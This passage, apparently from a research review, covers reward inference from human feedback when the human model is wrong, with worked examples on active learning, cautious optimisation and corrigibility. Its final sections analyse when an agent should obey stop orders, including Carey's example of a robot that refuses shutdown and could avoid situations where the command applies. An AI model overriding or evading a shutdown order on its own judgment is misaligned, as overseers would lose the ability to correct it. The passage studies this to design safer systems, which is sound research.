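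Some of the combined agent's advantage may also come from having more data. In a separate comparison without errors, Baur and colleagues gave every agent 64 pieces of feedback in total. The agent with all four kinds of feedback scored only 62 in the cliff grid and 53 in the sparse grid, where the agent with comparisons alone scored 70.

All the feedback was synthetic, and apart from the extra noise in the ratings, the experimenters changed only the parameters of models that had the right form. Real people may carry the same bias into every kind of feedback. Someone who discounts the future too steeply may take the early reward in a demonstration and also prefer it in a comparison. Both kinds of feedback would then support the same wrong reward, and the agent would become even more confident in it.

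### Asking about what the person overlooked

More feedback is most useful if it covers what the earlier feedback left out. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies people who can't attend to everything while they teach. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person nearby. Under a standard Boltzmann model, this would be evidence that the teacher doesn't care about that distance.

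The method starts with an earlier technique that sorts features into three groups: those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned poorly, and irrelevant ones that appeared only by coincidence. The robot keeps its belief about the well-learned features, discards what it inferred about the poorly learned ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly learned features, so the questions are mostly about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on, in which case it assumes that the answer depends only on that feature.

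In two simulated tasks, the method achieved 13% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11% more after ten. The largest gain was 31%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, both the new starting belief and the explanations improved the inferred reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer, but their rankings afterwards showed no clear preference for those questions.

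The study gave the robot the correct grouping of features, which it would normally have to infer. Merker and colleagues found in simulation that a robot that mistakes a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one discards good information and must ask several questions to recover it. The opposite mistake is probably worse, because the robot keeps a false belief and has little reason to ask about it. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, explanations improved performance at first but later reduced it, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

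A more general problem with active learning is that an overconfident agent expects to learn little from asking questions. After 100 choices in the delayed-reward example, the agent gives the true hypothesis a probability of 1 in 3.6 million, so it expects less than a hundred-thousandth of a bit of information from any question that could tell the two rewards apart. Asking the person about a one-step delay could expose the wrong discount factor, but by its own calculation the agent has almost no reason to ask. Active learning also can't distinguish two rewards that would produce the same answers to every question the agent can ask.

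### Optimising less

An agent that can't find the error in its planner model can still limit the regret it causes. The agent might stay close to behaviour that people have already tried, or choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the plausible rewards.

Consider again the agent that learnt from ratings of past meals (60% soup, 39.9% pasta and 0.1% liver) and values the three dishes at 3, 2 and 4, the last on very little evidence. A common way to stay close to known behaviour is to subtract a penalty for the KL divergence from it. This gives the policy

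π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / τ)

where π₀ is the known behaviour, r is the inferred reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. At τ = 1, the agent orders soup on 80% of days, pasta on 20% and liver on 0.4%. The table compares the regret per day if liver is really worth 0 with the regret if the agent's value of 4 is right.

| Policy | Regret if liver is worth 0 | Regret if liver is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
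| Copy past meals | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Stay close to past meals (τ = 1) | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| Best under the worst plausible reward: always soup | 0 | 1 |
| Optimise the inferred reward fully: always liver | 3 | 0 |

A cautious agent avoids most or all of a loss of 3 if liver is worth 0, but gives up about 1 if the inferred reward was right. Always ordering soup has lower expected regret than always ordering liver whenever the chance that liver is worth 0 exceeds 25%. The agent's regret also depends on the strength of the penalty. At τ = 0.1, the agent orders liver on 97% of days, and its regret if liver is worth 0 rises to 2.92.

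Optimising for the worst plausible reward is less straightforward than it looks in the table, because we can infer only differences in reward from human choices. Suppose we subtract 10 from the value of every dish under the hypothesis that values liver at 4. The preferences stay the same, but the dishes are now worth −7, −8 and −6 under that hypothesis. The worst outcome for soup becomes −7 and the worst for liver −6, so the cautious agent orders liver every day. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret avoids this problem, because regret also depends only on differences in reward. It would choose soup with or without the subtraction.

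Caution also protects only against errors the agent considers possible. In the delayed-reward example, an agent that is sure of its discount factor has a narrow range of plausible rewards around 0.77, all of which favour the early reward, so even its worst-case choice has a regret of 0.81. Staying close to the person's behaviour with τ = 1 reduces the regret to 0.52. This is still higher than the 0.47 from copying the person, because the inferred reward pushes the agent in the wrong direction.

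The agent does better if it allows for any discount factor from 0.90 to 0.99. The later reward could then be anything from 0.77 to 2. The agent's maximum regret is 0.30 if it waits and 0.81 if it takes the early reward, so an agent that minimizes maximum regret will wait. To make this choice, it only needs a range that includes the person's true discount factor.

### Accepting correction

The remaining safeguard is to let people overrule the agent. An agent that is unsure of the reward has a reason to accept this, since the person's instruction is evidence about what they want. Suppose an action is worth 4 to the person with probability p and −6 otherwise, while stopping is worth 0. The person knows which is true but gives the wrong instruction with probability e. If the person tells the agent to stop, stopping has the higher expected value when

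6(1 − p)(1 − e) > 4pe

If the agent is 80% sure that the action is good, it should obey the person unless the person is wrong more than 27% of the time. If the person is wrong only 1% of the time, the agent should obey unless it is more than 99.3% sure that the action is good.

Both sides of this comparison depend on the planner model. An agent that becomes certain of a false reward will pass the 99.3% threshold and override the person. An agent that misjudges the person's reliability can make the wrong choice even if its uncertainty about the reward is reasonable. At p = 0.8, an agent that believes e is 30% will ignore an instruction to stop, even though the instruction is right 96% of the time if e is actually 1%.

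Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the trade-off over a series of orders. They proved that a robot that has a correct model and maximises expected reward never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the person never makes mistakes. As the first robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. It can therefore do better than the obedient robot only by sometimes disobeying, and its advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes.

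Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models. A robot that uses maximum likelihood takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how random the person is, because this error only rescales the inferred reward. A robot that averages over a Bayesian posterior can act differently, because its prior fixes the scale. If the robot's model omits features that the person cares about, it disobeys more often than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. Extra, irrelevant features make it more obedient, so they recommend erring towards a more complex model. But Bobu and colleagues worry that richer models make misfit harder to notice.

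Milli and colleagues also suggest that a maximum-likelihood robot is probably missing features if it would disobey people's first orders. Such a robot should almost always follow a person's first order, because it can nearly always find a reward that makes a single order the best choice. In their related proposal, the robot obeys for a fixed number of steps and then checks how accurately its model predicts the person's orders. This check misses the same errors as other tests of fit.

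An order also has to be informative enough to correct the agent. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is optimal under two possible goals. Suppose k actions are optimal under the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions that are optimal under the other. Even if the person never makes a mistake, seeing the action multiplies the odds of the true goal by only m/k. If k = 1, m = 2 and the agent initially gives the true goal a probability of 1%, that probability rises only to about 2%.

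*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a robot can lose all reason to obey. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. If the person then tells it to shut down, which is worth 0, it refuses, because continuing is worth more under every hypothesis it considers. In 5% of all cases the person loses 50, and the possible gains in the other cases don't make up for that on average.

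The error Carey studies is in the robot's reward function, but he points out that a wrong prior would have the same effect and that a wrong discount rate can cause related problems. The theorems in favour of letting the robot decide require it to have the correct posterior over rewards, which a robot with a wrong planner model generally doesn't have.

In Carey's example, the outcome improves if the designers program the robot to shut down on command, whatever it has inferred. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which gives an average value of 0.9. This stops working if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command applies. Designers could compensate the robot for the reward it expects to lose by shutting down, but it would then avoid the command for even a slight gain. Carey concludes that we should look for systems that obey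 a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component is correct, rather than that the entire prior and reward function are.
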